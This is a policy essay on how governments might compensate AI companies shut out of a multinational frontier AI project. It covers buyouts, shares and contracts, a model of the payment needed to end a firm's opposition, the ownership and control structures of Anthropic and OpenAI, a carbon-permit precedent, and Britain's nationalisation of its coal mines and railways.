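# Paying Off AI Companies Shut Out of a Joint Frontier Project: Buyouts, Shares and Contracts

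## The firms a joint AI project would shut out, and what they could be offered

A joint project is a programme, run or overseen by several governments, that builds the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and holds a legal or practical monopoly on doing so. Developers call the most advanced models of the day "frontier" models and build them by training, which means running huge amounts of data through many thousands of specialised chips. No joint project exists today, but researchers have published several designs for one. These usually require the companies that now lead the field, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to stop training frontier models or to do it on the project's behalf. An excluded firm is a developer that may no longer train frontier models on its own account once the joint project exists. Excluded firms and their investors would have the money and the motive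 to fight such a plan, and governments might try to pay them to accept it.

Governments have not come close to shutting firms out of frontier AI. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Both measures would leave private developers in business.

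### Why the designs call for a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an early and strict design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any work a person can. In their plan, one secure facility would do all the world's advanced AI research, and member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any outside training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model). A later design, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat and sets the limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. Its nine founding members, led by the United States, would forbid larger runs unless the project approved them. Which companies are shut out depends on where the limit is set.

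The main argument for a monopoly is that it gives the developer more time. Many advocates expect AI to take over AI research itself, after which progress could become extremely fast. Bostrom (2025), setting out this view in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, explains that a developer with competitors close behind can hardly stop to test its safeguards, because it may lose the race to somebody less careful. A developer without competitors could pause, and Forethought thinks that even a few months could be hugely valuable. The monopolist could also hold back the most dangerous uses of AI and more easily protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Forethought's support for this argument is tentative, and it lists concentration of power, reduced innovation and bad bureaucratic decisions among the dangers of a monopoly.

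Most of the excluded firms' losses would come from a ban on frontier work outside the joint project, since Bostrom points out that competing companies would carry on unless governments also agreed to prohibit it. Governments might not need an explicit ban. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the US government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence, to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. That use of the Act is contested. If it worked, an excluded firm would face a shortage of chips rather than a ban, and would find it harder to say what the government had taken from it.

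The losses also depend on how much the ban covers and how long it lasts. A companion note, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, would reserve for the project only large training runs aimed at automating AI research or at potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Other companies could still do and sell cutting-edge work. With subsidies and a chance to buy shares in the project, they might end up better off than they are now. This would greatly reduce the compensation needed, provided that regulators can tell permitted models from prohibited ones and outsiders cannot easily turn a permitted model into a prohibited one. The note admits that this may prove too difficult. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that most proposals to limit AI development expect the limits to end eventually.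 A firm shut out for three years loses less than one shut out permanently, though three years may be long enough to lose the staff and customers that put it at the frontier.

### Who loses, and what they lose

Suppose a hypothetical developer, Larkfield, has a billion shares at $100 each, for a market value of $100 billion. Investors have put $25 billion into it. Of its market value, $60 billion depends on frontier models it has yet to build, and $40 billion on products it can keep selling after a ban.

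The developer itself loses its future line of business. It keeps its existing models, customers and brand, but the project's models will eventually outperform what it sells, so even the $40 billion is at risk. It also keeps its debts and commitments. If Larkfield has promised a cloud company $30 billion for computing over the next five years, most of it for training runs that have become illegal, it may still have to pay.

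Its share price falls from $100 to about $40. An early investor who bought at $10 still holds shares worth about four times what they paid, while a pension fund that bought last month at $100 has lost about 60% of its investment.

Staff who hold stock lose in the same way, and stock options can become worthless. An option to buy at $50 is worth $50 when the shares trade at $100 and nothing when they trade at $40. Researchers also lose their choice of employer, since only the project and its contractors may do frontier work. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the project's scientists accept lifestyle monitoring and agree not to do similar work after they leave.

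The cloud companies' position is more mixed. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the cost of training has driven every frontier developer into a partnership with one of the big cloud providers. Some of these providers also own part of the developer, and some compete with the developer they partly own. Fortune (2026) described Amazon as owning part of Anthropic while selling rival models through its own platform. Under a ban, such a company would lose a customer and part of its investment, but it might win business from the joint project, which has to rent or build its computing somewhere. The cloud providers would also police the ban under the 2023 plan, so governments would need their help however much they had lost.

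The effect on chip makers depends almost entirely on the project's design. Forethought wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and argues that chip companies need not lose if demand rises enough. The 2023 plan would first build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, expand only slowly after that, and restrict the supply of advanced chips, which would hurt chip makers' sales.

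All these groups can lobby, sue, refuse to cooperate, or move people and assets abroad. Bostrom writes that American defence contractors have protected themselves by lobbying, hiring through the "revolving door" with government and placing factories in key political districts. He suggests that an AGI company could also keep data centres and model weights overseas to make seizure less attractive. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already sued over a much smaller imposition than a ban, a Californian law on disclosing training data. According to Lawfare, it appealed after a federal court refused to suspend the law. Refusing to cooperate can backfire. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* recounts how Anthropic and the US Department of War fell out in early 2026 over military use of Anthropic's models, after which the department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and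 then designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, that clash brought the question of state control over AI developers into public view.

### Buyout, shares and contracts

The designs give little detail on what the firms would get. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside political feasibility. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage lists incentives for companies among the details he leaves unspecified in his "CERN for AI", a joint project named after the European physics laboratory. Forethought would let companies buy shares, partly to make the plan "more palatable to the private sector". Governments could offer buyouts, shares, contracts or a combination of these.

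A buyout is a purchase of a firm, or of its frontier business, by a state or by the project. If the project buys the whole of Larkfield at the old price, the shareholders receive $100 billion in cash or government bonds and no longer own a company. If it buys only the frontier business, Larkfield receives $60 billion and keeps its $40 billion products business, while the project gets the unreleased models, the research code and the data centres. The researchers can still resign, and much of what makes a frontier developer valuable is their knowledge. The deal also leaves Larkfield with no stake in the project, so it gets nothing if the project goes on to earn trillions.

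Shares would tie Larkfield to the project's fortunes. Suppose the project is worth $2 trillion and gives Larkfield 3 percent. The next day Larkfield has its products business and a certificate worth $60 billion on paper, but no new cash, and under Forethought's terms no vote. The certificate could multiply in value, or pay nothing for years if the project uses its monopoly to slow down, which is what the monopoly is for. It matters, too, whether the firm receives the shares or merely may buy them, as in Forethought's plan. A firm that pays $60 billion for shares worth $60 billion has gained an opportunity and recovered none of its loss. (A separate idea, which Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, described in July 2026, runs the other way: the leading AI companies would give US sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity.)

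Contracts offer work or access in place of money or ownership. The project might hire Larkfield to test its models, run its data centres or adapt its systems for hospitals and banks, or might license the models to Larkfield for its own products. Larkfield would have orders right away, so its staff would have work and its cloud partner would still have a customer, which neither cash nor shares would guarantee. But a contract's total value overstates how much it compensates the firm. An order worth $10 billion a year for ten years totals $100 billion, yet if a fifth of that is profit, Larkfield earns $20 billion over a decade, against a loss of $60 billion today.

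### Paying for fairness and paying for consent

Governments might pay Larkfield to be fair to its investors or to win its consent, and these two reasons are easily confused. The fairness argument is that investors put money into a lawful business, the state closed it for everyone's benefit, and it seems wrong that they alone should bear the cost. The consent argument is that the project needs treaties, laws and cooperation, Larkfield can obstruct all of them, and a payment might persuade it not to.

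A fair payment and the price of Larkfield's consent can differ widely. A fair payment might be the $25 billion investors put in or the $60 billion they lost, depending on what one thinks the state owes them. The price of consent depends on Larkfield's chances in a fight. If its lawyers and lobbyists think it will probably lose, it might settle for $10 billion. If it can count on the few legislators whose votes decide the matter, it might demand more than it stands to lose.

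The recipients also differ in how much they have lost and how much their consent matters. A pension fund with 1 percent of Larkfield has lost $600 million. It has as good a claim as anyone on grounds of fairness, but because it has no lobbyists, there is little reason to pay it for its consent. A leading researcher may have lost only a few million dollars in options, yet the project could lose months if she declines to join. Her consent is worth far more than her loss, but she may want something other than money. The cloud company has lost part of its stake but may already favour the project if it expects to host it.

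Legal entitlement to compensation doesn't match either reason very well. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. LawAI, discussing the xAI case, distinguishes a "per se" taking, in which the government appropriates property outright, from a regulatory taking, in which it imposes unjustified conditions that substantially undermine the property's value. Analysts at the Cato Institute (2026) argued that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to make AI companies hand over half their stock would probably violate the clause, because stock is private property. A ban on frontier training leaves the stock with its owners but destroys much of its value, so it looks more like a regulatory taking, for which the claim to compensation is less certain. A court might award Larkfield nothing, which would leave its opposition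 as strong as before.

People also disagree about whether compensating shareholders would be fair. In the filing for its 2026 stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it might face "disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*) and that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Anyone who bought shares after reading that can hardly claim to be completely surprised by strict regulation, and probably paid a little less because of the warnings. But a general warning is much weaker than notice that governments will close the business. Sanders argues that the companies built their models on the work of millions of writers, artists and scientists without permission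 or payment (quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). On that view, the public's claim comes before the shareholders', and a government that paid the shareholders anyway would be doing so to get their consent.

### Firms inside the project and firms outside it

A joint project could treat some developers differently from others. Forethought proposes that the project contract the work out to one or more existing companies, and gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. Like the companies left out, a contractor would give up its own frontier training, and the project would own the models the contractor built. But the contractor's researchers would keep working, on bigger training runs than the company could have afforded alone. A contractor therefore needs terms on fees, ownership and what happens if the project later replaces it, while the companies left out need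 terms on what they have lost.

Bostrom describes another route, in which governments favour one corporation and it buys its competitors and merges them into its own effort. The competitors would then get a takeover price instead of a public payment, though they would be selling under the threat of official obstruction and might not get much. In either case, until governments name the contractor, every leading developer can hope to be chosen and has some reason to stay on good terms with them. The firms that miss out lose that reason once the choice is announced, so a government that wants their support should settle the terms for the losers before it picks the winner.

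## How large a payment would end a firm's opposition

A firm shut out of the joint project can accept a government payment and drop its opposition, or it can spend money on lawyers and lobbyists to try to stop the project. Its acceptance price is the smallest payment for which it would drop its opposition.

### Deriving the price

Suppose now that Larkfield is about the size of today's leading developers. It is worth V = $1,000 billion if the project fails and L = $300 billion if the project goes ahead. The project goes ahead if nobody fights it, but if Larkfield fights, it has a probability q of blocking the project. Fighting costs Larkfield c, win or lose. If it fights and loses, it may still receive compensation s.

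If Larkfield accepts a payment b, it ends up with L + b. If it fights, it has V with probability q and L + s with probability 1 − q, less the cost c. Its average result from fighting is therefore qV + (1 − q)(L + s) − c. Larkfield accepts if L + b is at least as much, and subtracting L from both sides gives

b ≥ q(V − L) + (1 − q)s − c

The right-hand side is the acceptance price. Suppose Larkfield has a one-in-five chance of winning (q = 0.2), the fight costs $5 billion, and a defeated firm gets nothing. The price is 0.2 × 700 − 5, or $135 billion. A hold-harmless payment, which would leave the owners as well off as if the project had never existed, is the full $700 billion. A government that only wanted Larkfield to stop fighting could pay less than a fifth of the damage.

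For a firm as large as Larkfield, the cost of the fight hardly affects the payment needed to end its opposition. Doubling its legal and lobbying budget from $5 billion to $10 billion lowers that payment only to $130 billion, while each extra percentage point on its chance of winning raises it by $7 billion. If the chance is below about 0.7 percent, fighting isn't worth even the original $5 billion, and the firm should give up without any payment.

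Nobody knows q. If Larkfield's lawyers put it at 0.4, the firm will ask for $275 billion, while officials who put it at 0.1 will think $65 billion is enough. Larkfield also has a reason to exaggerate its chances, so officials can't rely on its estimate alone.

Fighting the project may be worthwhile even for a firm that expects to lose. Suppose a losing fight delays the project by two years, and Larkfield earns an extra $20 billion in each of them. That $40 billion has the same effect as compensation after a defeat, so it raises the acceptance price from $135 billion to $167 billion. If Larkfield instead expects to lose government business worth $50 billion as punishment for a failed fight, its price falls from $135 billion to $95 billion.

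### Compensation that firms get whatever they do

Suppose a law guarantees Larkfield $300 billion if the project goes ahead, whether or not it has fought. Fighting is then much less risky for the firm, because it gets the $300 billion even if it loses. The acceptance price becomes 140 + 0.8 × 300 − 5, or $375 billion.

Larkfield would have received $300 billion of that $375 billion anyway if the project passed, so only the remaining $75 billion is payment for its silence. The guarantee therefore reduces the payment for silence from $135 billion to $75 billion but nearly triples the total. In this example, each dollar guaranteed to a defeated firm adds 80 cents to the total a firm will ask for to stay quiet.

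A government might prefer to pay every excluded firm the same amount and attach no conditions. Then b and s are equal, and the formula reduces to b ≥ (V − L) − c/q. For Larkfield this is 700 − 25, or $675 billion, almost the full hold-harmless payment. The payment has to be this large because Larkfield would receive it even if it fought the project and lost. Larkfield would lose the payment only if it blocked the project and kept its business, so the payment discourages a fight only by making that outcome less attractive.

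This makes it awkward to compensate investors fairly and buy a firm's consent at the same time. If investors deserve compensation because the state closed a lawful business, they deserve it just as much if the firm sues and loses. But a government that accepts this has to pay five times as much for Larkfield's silence as one that leaves defeated firms with nothing (assuming it makes no separate payment for silence). A government also cannot always leave them with nothing, because the courts may award a legal minimum.

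Conditional payment is cheaper, but the government needs a condition it can enforce. Firms routinely give up legal claims in settlements, and courts can hold them to that. A promise never to lobby against the project again would be harder to enforce, particularly in the United States, where the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. Even if a firm kept such a promise, its investors, suppliers and former executives might still lobby against the project, because the promise would not bind them. Larkfield would also have to believe that a later government would keep the promise to pay.

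### Firms that fight together

If ten developers each have the same $700 billion at stake, each is unlikely to have a one-in-five chance of stopping the project. Suppose that each adds only 0.02 to the chance of blocking it, so that all ten add 0.2. A firm acting alone then has an acceptance price of 0.02 × 700 − 5, or $9 billion. Paying all ten that price would cost $90 billion.

If the ten firms bargain as one, each compares the offer with what the whole group could win. The price per firm rises to 0.2 × 700 − 5, or $135 billion. The total is $1,350 billion, fifteen times as much as before, although the firms are no stronger and their losses are no larger. The price rises because blocking the project benefits all ten firms. Alone, Larkfield counts only the $14 billion that its effort is worth to its own shareholders, while the group also counts the $126 billion that effort is worth to the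 other nine.

The firms can get the higher price only if they settle as a group. If officials approach Larkfield privately while the other nine keep opposing the project, its departure lowers the chance of blocking the project only from 0.20 to 0.18. Larkfield would lose $14 billion in expected value but save $5 billion in costs, so it would be willing to leave for $9 billion, paid at once. The other nine could make the same calculation. A group that wants $135 billion for each member therefore needs a way to stop members from settling separately, such as a joint fund that they pay into in advance or an agreement that they must all sign together.

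American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together, but it might be less permissive if they agree on the price at which they would all settle. Officials who try to buy off firms one at a time also face a problem if the firms' chances of blocking the project don't simply add up. If two or three firms have enough influence to block it by themselves, each of them can refuse the general offer in the hope of a better one.

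Shared ownership makes it easier for firms to cooperate in opposing a project. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, Google, which develops its own Gemini models, held 13.4 percent of Anthropic when it went public in November 2026. Microsoft and Nvidia, both shareholders in OpenAI, bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. An investor with money in several developers gains through each of them when a project is blocked, so it will spend more to block one. It also has little reason to want any of its companies to settle cheaply and leave the others exposed.

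### Who inside the firm would have to agree

The formula assumes that a firm acts like one person who cares only about the firm's market value. But the people who make a firm's decisions may own little of it and may want things that the share price doesn't measure.

Suppose Larkfield's founder controls the company but owns only 2 percent of it. If the project goes ahead, she loses $14 billion on her shares and control of the company, which she values at $10 billion. She has a one-in-five chance of winning a fight, so fighting is worth $4.8 billion to her, or $4.7 billion after her share of the cost. If the government pays all shareholders equally, it has to pay $235 billion for her to receive that much. Of that, $100 billion is needed only to get her the $2 billion that her chance of keeping control is worth. The government could pay her directly, but that would look like a bribe, and the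 other shareholders would probably sue.

Beliefs about the technology can raise or lower the price. A founder who thinks a government monopoly would be a disaster may refuse any sum, while one who fears the race between developers might welcome the project and accept less than the shareholders would like.

At Anthropic and OpenAI, control is now largely separate from financial ownership. The Anthropic figures below use the $83 price of its public offering, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The OpenAI figures come mostly from an unofficial table that an investor posted online in April 2026, after a funding round that valued the company at $852 billion. Parameter describes the table as apparently compiled from public filings and private share sales, and Particle News reports that the table's figure for Microsoft agrees with Microsoft's own filings.

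| Holder | Share of company | Amount paid | Value of holding | Formal control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Amazon | 14.6% | about $18bn | $161bn | no vote |
| Google | 13.4% | about $33bn | $147bn | no vote |
| Seven co-founders | about 13% | | about $139bn | 50.1% of shareholder votes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | none | none | none | elects most of the board |
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
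| Microsoft | 26.8% | about $13bn | $228bn | does not appoint the board |
| OpenAI Foundation | 25.8% | none | about $220bn | appoints the board |
| SoftBank | 11.7% | $64.6bn | $99bn | does not appoint the board |
| Nvidia | about 3.5% | $30.1bn | $29.6bn | does not appoint the board |

At Anthropic, the bodies with formal control get little or nothing from a payment to shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who hold a single special share, chooses a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, describes the trustees as financially disinterested and their share as carrying no economic rights. In October 2026, four of the five seats were held by a charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist who advises the government, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of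 the Federal Reserve. A higher price per share would not make any of them richer through the trust, so officials would have to persuade them that the project was a good idea.

The seven co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, but their 50.1 percent of the vote comes from a special share with no economic rights. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If Anthropic received $135 billion and passed it on to all its shareholders, each co-founder would get somewhat more than $2 billion and keep about $0.5 billion after honouring the pledge. Some may care a great deal about what the charities could do with the rest, but a payment through the shares is still a weak way to influence people who have promised to give most of it away.

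The other shareholders couldn't force the co-founders to accept, because ordinary shares together never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote. However, if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary votes. A divided group of founders could leave the decision to investors who mainly want the money.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The board could therefore take less than the acceptance price if it thinks the joint project is safer, or turn down more than that price if it thinks the project is dangerous.

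OpenAI is a public benefit corporation too, but the body that controls it is also one of its largest owners. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the business and that the two have the same mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If the project cut OpenAI's value by 70 percent, as in the Larkfield example, the Foundation would lose roughly $154 billion. Its share of a $135 billion payment would be about $35 billion, compared with the roughly $41 million in grants it made in 2025, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). So the Foundation has a financial reason to bargain that Anthropic's trust lacks, though its directors would also have to decide whether taking the money was consistent with the mission.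 The April table lists OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with no shares, so a payment to shareholders would give him nothing, and he would lose much of his role.

Investors are easier to deal with, because most of them want money. The formula doesn't include what they paid for their shares. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon's early loans to Anthropic convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, while buyers in the public offering paid $83. If the project cut the share price from $83 to about $25, Amazon would still have a large profit and the new buyers would have lost 70 percent of their money. But both would have $58 a share less than they would have had without the project, so with Larkfield's odds both should settle for about $11 a share.

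In practice the new buyers may be angrier and keener to sue. A government concerned with fairness might also offer to cover any loss on what investors put in. That would fully satisfy those who bought at $83. Amazon would get nothing for its early shares, which even at $25 are worth several times their cost, so it would still have strong reason to fight. At OpenAI the same offer would please Nvidia, whose holding was worth slightly less than it had paid, but Microsoft, whose investment had grown more than seventeenfold, would get nothing. SoftBank would be in between. After a 70 percent fall its $99 billion holding would be worth about $30 billion, and the government would pay it roughly $35 billion.

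The biggest investors have other interests that no payment for their shares would cover. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing. Both might care a good deal about whether a settlement left Anthropic able to pay. Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 (Fortune 2025), but that access would soon be worth much less if OpenAI stopped building frontier models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have no vote at Anthropic, but they are powerful lobbyists and could continue the fight after Anthropic had settled.

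Anthropic's employees receive a special class of stock that has no economic rights and lets them vote on only a few matters, so they have little formal power over a settlement. But they can resign, so even if a payment wins over the board and investors, the researchers may need a separate offer.

### A cheaper precedent from carbon permits

All these prices start from the damage the project does to the firm. In climate policy, economists have found that compensating an industry in full can be surprisingly cheap. Under a permit system, a company must hold a permit for each ton of carbon it emits, and the government can sell the permits or give some away. In *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies* (2001), Lans Bovenberg and Lawrence Goulder used a model of the whole US economy to work out how many free permits would keep the share values of the fossil-fuel industries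 unchanged. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, the answer was roughly 4 percent of the permits for coal and 15 percent for oil and gas.

The share is so small because customers bear most of the cost. Suppose that coal companies sell 100 million tons a year and the government issues permits for only 90 million, which trade at $25 a ton. The permits are worth $2.25 billion. If the scarcity raises the price of coal by $22.50 a ton, the companies are only $2.50 a ton worse off after paying for their permits. They lose $225 million on the coal they still sell, and perhaps another $12 million on the coal they no longer sell. Giving them about 11 percent of the permits would cover both losses. Giving them every permit would make them far richer than they were before the limit. Bovenberg and Goulder warn against such overcompensation because the government could instead sell the permits and use the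 revenue to cut other taxes.

This is a hold-harmless calculation, comparable to Larkfield's $700 billion rather than its $135 billion. If the result applied to frontier AI, governments could fully compensate the excluded firms for a small fraction of the restriction's value, and would have little need to bargain over anyone's chances of winning in court.

The coal result probably doesn't apply to a ban. The coal companies recover most of their costs because they go on selling coal at a higher price. An excluded firm has no frontier models to sell, so it can't pass its losses on to customers. Any extra profit from scarcity goes to the joint project. The project could share that profit with the firms, but if the project is worth $2 trillion, fully compensating one firm of Larkfield's new size would take 35 percent of that value, and compensating three would take more than the whole.

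A monopoly that charged as much as it could might be worth more than all the firms it replaced, in which case a modest share for each might be enough to end their opposition. But a project that used its monopoly to slow down, as the designs intend, would earn less. The carbon result would fit better if governments capped total frontier training and gave existing developers tradable permits for part of it, because the developers would stay in business and there would be no monopoly.

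Bovenberg and Goulder also had decades of data on how much coal and oil people buy at different prices. Nobody has comparable data for AI systems that don't exist yet, and most of the $700 billion in the Larkfield example is a guess about what such systems will earn.

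## How Britain paid for its coal mines and railways

Britain's Labour government, which took office in July 1945, bought out two of the country's largest industries, taking over the coal mines on 1 January 1947 and the railways on 1 January 1948. The *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946* gave a new public body, the National Coal Board, the sole right to mine coal in Great Britain, with a few exceptions. That left a colliery company in much the same legal position as a firm excluded from a joint AI project. One large difference is that the state wanted the pits and kept working them, so it was paying for something it could use.

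The government valued the two industries differently. For coal, a tribunal decided what the whole industry was worth, and officials then spent roughly a decade dividing the total among the companies. For the railways, ministers based compensation on the Stock Exchange price of each share and bond. This was much quicker, but many investors thought the compensation was unfairly low.

### One sum for the coal industry

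In a cabinet memorandum, the Ministry of Fuel and Power proposed sending the question of compensation to arbitration and delaying the coal nationalisation bill until the arbitrators had reported. The government published the bill in December 1945 without waiting, but it did let a tribunal set the price, on terms agreed with the Mining Association, the coal owners' trade body. Lord Jowitt, the Lord Chancellor, helped to negotiate the agreement. He told Parliament that he had suggested the tribunal's three members, two senior judges and a leading accountant (Hansard, 1946).

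The tribunal had to fix a single total for the whole industry, called the global sum. According to the Evening Post's *Nationalisation Bill* (1945), it could not add anything to compensate for the sale being compulsory or to cover the expense of dividing the money. The usual way to value such a business was to estimate its net maintainable revenue, the yearly profit it was expected to keep earning, and multiply that by a number of years' purchase. A business earning £10 million a year is worth £120 million at 12 years' purchase. Buyers will accept only a lower multiplier if they think the profits are risky or unlikely to last.

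The tribunal sat for six weeks and awarded £164,660,000, the Greymouth Evening Star's *State Ownership* (1946) reported. It did not publish its calculations. When an MP asked for the revenue estimate and the number of years' purchase, Emanuel Shinwell, the Minister of Fuel and Power, replied that the tribunal had given him only the total and had no duty to give more (Hansard, 1946). The award could have been based on revenue of £20.6 million a year at 8 years' purchase, or £13.7 million at 12, so an owner who thought it too low could not tell whether the tribunal had underestimated the profits or exaggerated the risks. The hearings were also private, by consent of both sides, and Shinwell declined to publish them (Hansard, 1946).

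Later figures give a rough idea of the multiplier. In 1949 Shinwell's successor, Hugh Gaitskell, expected that paying the companies a third of their recent yearly profit would cost about £8 million, which implies a yearly profit of about £24 million. Compensation eventually came to around £310 million on one official count, or about 13 times that profit. The profit and compensation figures both include side businesses such as coke ovens as well as the pits, and the profits date from years of wartime control, so the tribunal's own multiplier may have been quite different.

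### Dividing the sum among the collieries

A fixed total kept the government's bill for the pits from rising. It also set the companies against each other, because any extra money for one had to come from the others.

The Act laid down the procedure. A Central Valuation Board first split the £164.66 million among the coalfields, which officials had grouped into valuation districts. A board in each district then valued every "compensation unit", normally everything that one company owned there. It had to estimate what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller in the open market on 1 January 1947 if Parliament had never passed the Act. These values only decided how the district's money was split. Each company received

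payment = district's share × (company's value ÷ total of all values in the district) + value of its subsidiary assets

If a district's share was £36 million and its board valued the pits there at £40 million, each company received 90 percent of its valuation.

Subsidiary assets, such as coke ovens and brickworks, were outside the global sum. The district boards valued them separately, and the government paid that value in full. Companies therefore had a reason to argue that an asset was subsidiary whenever they expected the boards to scale the coal values down. To limit such arguments, the Act adopted accountants' existing practice, as of June 1939, for deciding what counted as coal mining. Accountants had long had to make that distinction because miners' wages before the war had depended on each district's results. The Act sent objections to two accountants, one from a firm that had acted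 for the owners and one from a firm that had acted for the miners.

No owner could refuse to sell. The pits passed to the Coal Board on the vesting date even if their valuation was unfinished, and owners could dispute only the amount of compensation. A company that disliked its draft valuation could ask for a hearing and then for a review by an independent referee, whose decision was final (Hansard, 1950). This solved the holdout problem completely, but only because the government was buying mines. In a forced purchase of an AI company, the researchers could still resign.

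The state paid the companies rather than their shareholders because it was buying assets and leaving the companies in existence. Many had other businesses, and most had creditors. The Act transferred pits free of any legal claim a bondholder had over them, so the bondholder's rights had to attach to the compensation instead. If a company's investors disagreed about how to divide the money, a special tribunal could adjust their interests, taking account of the income each class of investor might have expected without nationalisation.

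Two smaller payments covered losses that a market valuation would leave out. A company that lost its pits but kept another business, such as an engineering works, had to support the same head office with less business. The government covered up to five years of that extra overhead. It also refunded, in cash, any capital spending that the Minister had approved since 1 August 1945. Without the refund, owners would have had little reason to invest in mines they were about to lose. The district boards deducted these refunds from their valuations so that nobody was paid twice.

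### Stock, cash and a long wait

The companies received most of their compensation in government bonds. Lord Jowitt told the Lords that the government didn't want a flood of compensation money on the market. The Treasury had to issue bonds whose market value on the day of issue equalled the compensation. Companies got cash for coal they had already dug, their stores and certain leases.

The company couldn't freely sell the stock it received. It could pass the stock to its own shareholders and bondholders, who could then sell it, and it could sell some to pay other creditors. While it remained in business, it could also sell some to raise capital if it satisfied the Treasury that the sale was necessary. According to an answer in Hansard, companies received £309.7 million in total, £242.2 million in stock and £67.5 million in cash. Companies in Yorkshire received £66.9 million, and those in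 the tiny Bristol coalfield received £31,904.

The companies waited years for most of this compensation. Ministers had hoped to settle nearly everything within two years of the takeover, but by March 1949, more than two years after it, the government had paid £24.1 million, according to yearly figures in Hansard (1953). The total reached £87.0 million in March 1951 and £203.7 million in November 1953. Museum Wales' *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act, 1946, report* shows that officials were still writing interim reports on the last stage in May 1956. The final figure given to Parliament was £388 million (Hansard, 1973). That is £78 million more than the district total, and neither answer explains the gap, though interest and other interim payments may account for part of it. By November 1953, nearly seven years after the takeover, the owners had received about half of the larger total, or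 about two-thirds of the smaller one.

Much of the delay came from the second stage. According to Gaitskell in Hansard (1949), the tribunal fixed the global sum in July 1946, but dividing it among the districts took until February 1949 because each district's companies "very naturally argued at considerable length" for a larger share. The Central Valuation Board also started late. Its first sessions were due in January 1948, a year after the Coal Board took over the mines, according to Hansard (1947). Colonel Lancaster, a Conservative MP, blamed the ministry and the boards rather than the companies. By 1951 some disputes had reached the courts, as Hansard (1951) records.

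The companies received an income while they waited for compensation. For the first two years, each could claim half its yearly profit from whichever of two wartime periods it chose, with a minimum of four pence per ton of coal. These payments replaced interest on the unpaid compensation. The government made up any shortfall against that interest, and companies kept any surplus. Gaitskell said the payments had come to substantially more than the interest. His 1949 bill continued them at a third of profit but required companies to return any surplus.

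So slow payment hurt less than the totals suggest, at least for owners who could live on the interim money. A company that wanted to invest its capital in a new business was worse off, because it had lost its pits in 1947 and might not receive the proceeds until 1952.

### Railway shares at the Stock Exchange price

The Minister of Transport, Alfred Barnes, announced the railway terms in November 1946, and Hansard (1946) printed them with a price for each security. Officials set the price at the average Stock Exchange price on 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 November 1946. If a security had been worth more before the 1945 election, its holder received the earlier price instead. Officials calculated that price by averaging six mid-month prices from February to July 1945. This gave investors some protection in case Labour's victory had pushed prices down. The securities that got the 1945 price included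 the lowest-ranking shares of the Southern and the London and North Eastern companies, according to Hansard's *Securities Values*.

Prices varied widely by company and type of security. For every £100 of nominal value, Great Western Railway ordinary stock was worth about £59, compared with £29.50 for London Midland and Scottish ordinary stock and £3.63 for London and North Eastern deferred stock. The Great Western's 5 percent debentures, bonds with a first claim on its income, were worth £142.38 per £100.

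Each holder received compensation stock of equal value directly rather than through the company, and could sell it at once. The state could do this because it was taking over everything the railway companies did, leaving no business to look after. Barnes left the interest rate open until the date of issue.

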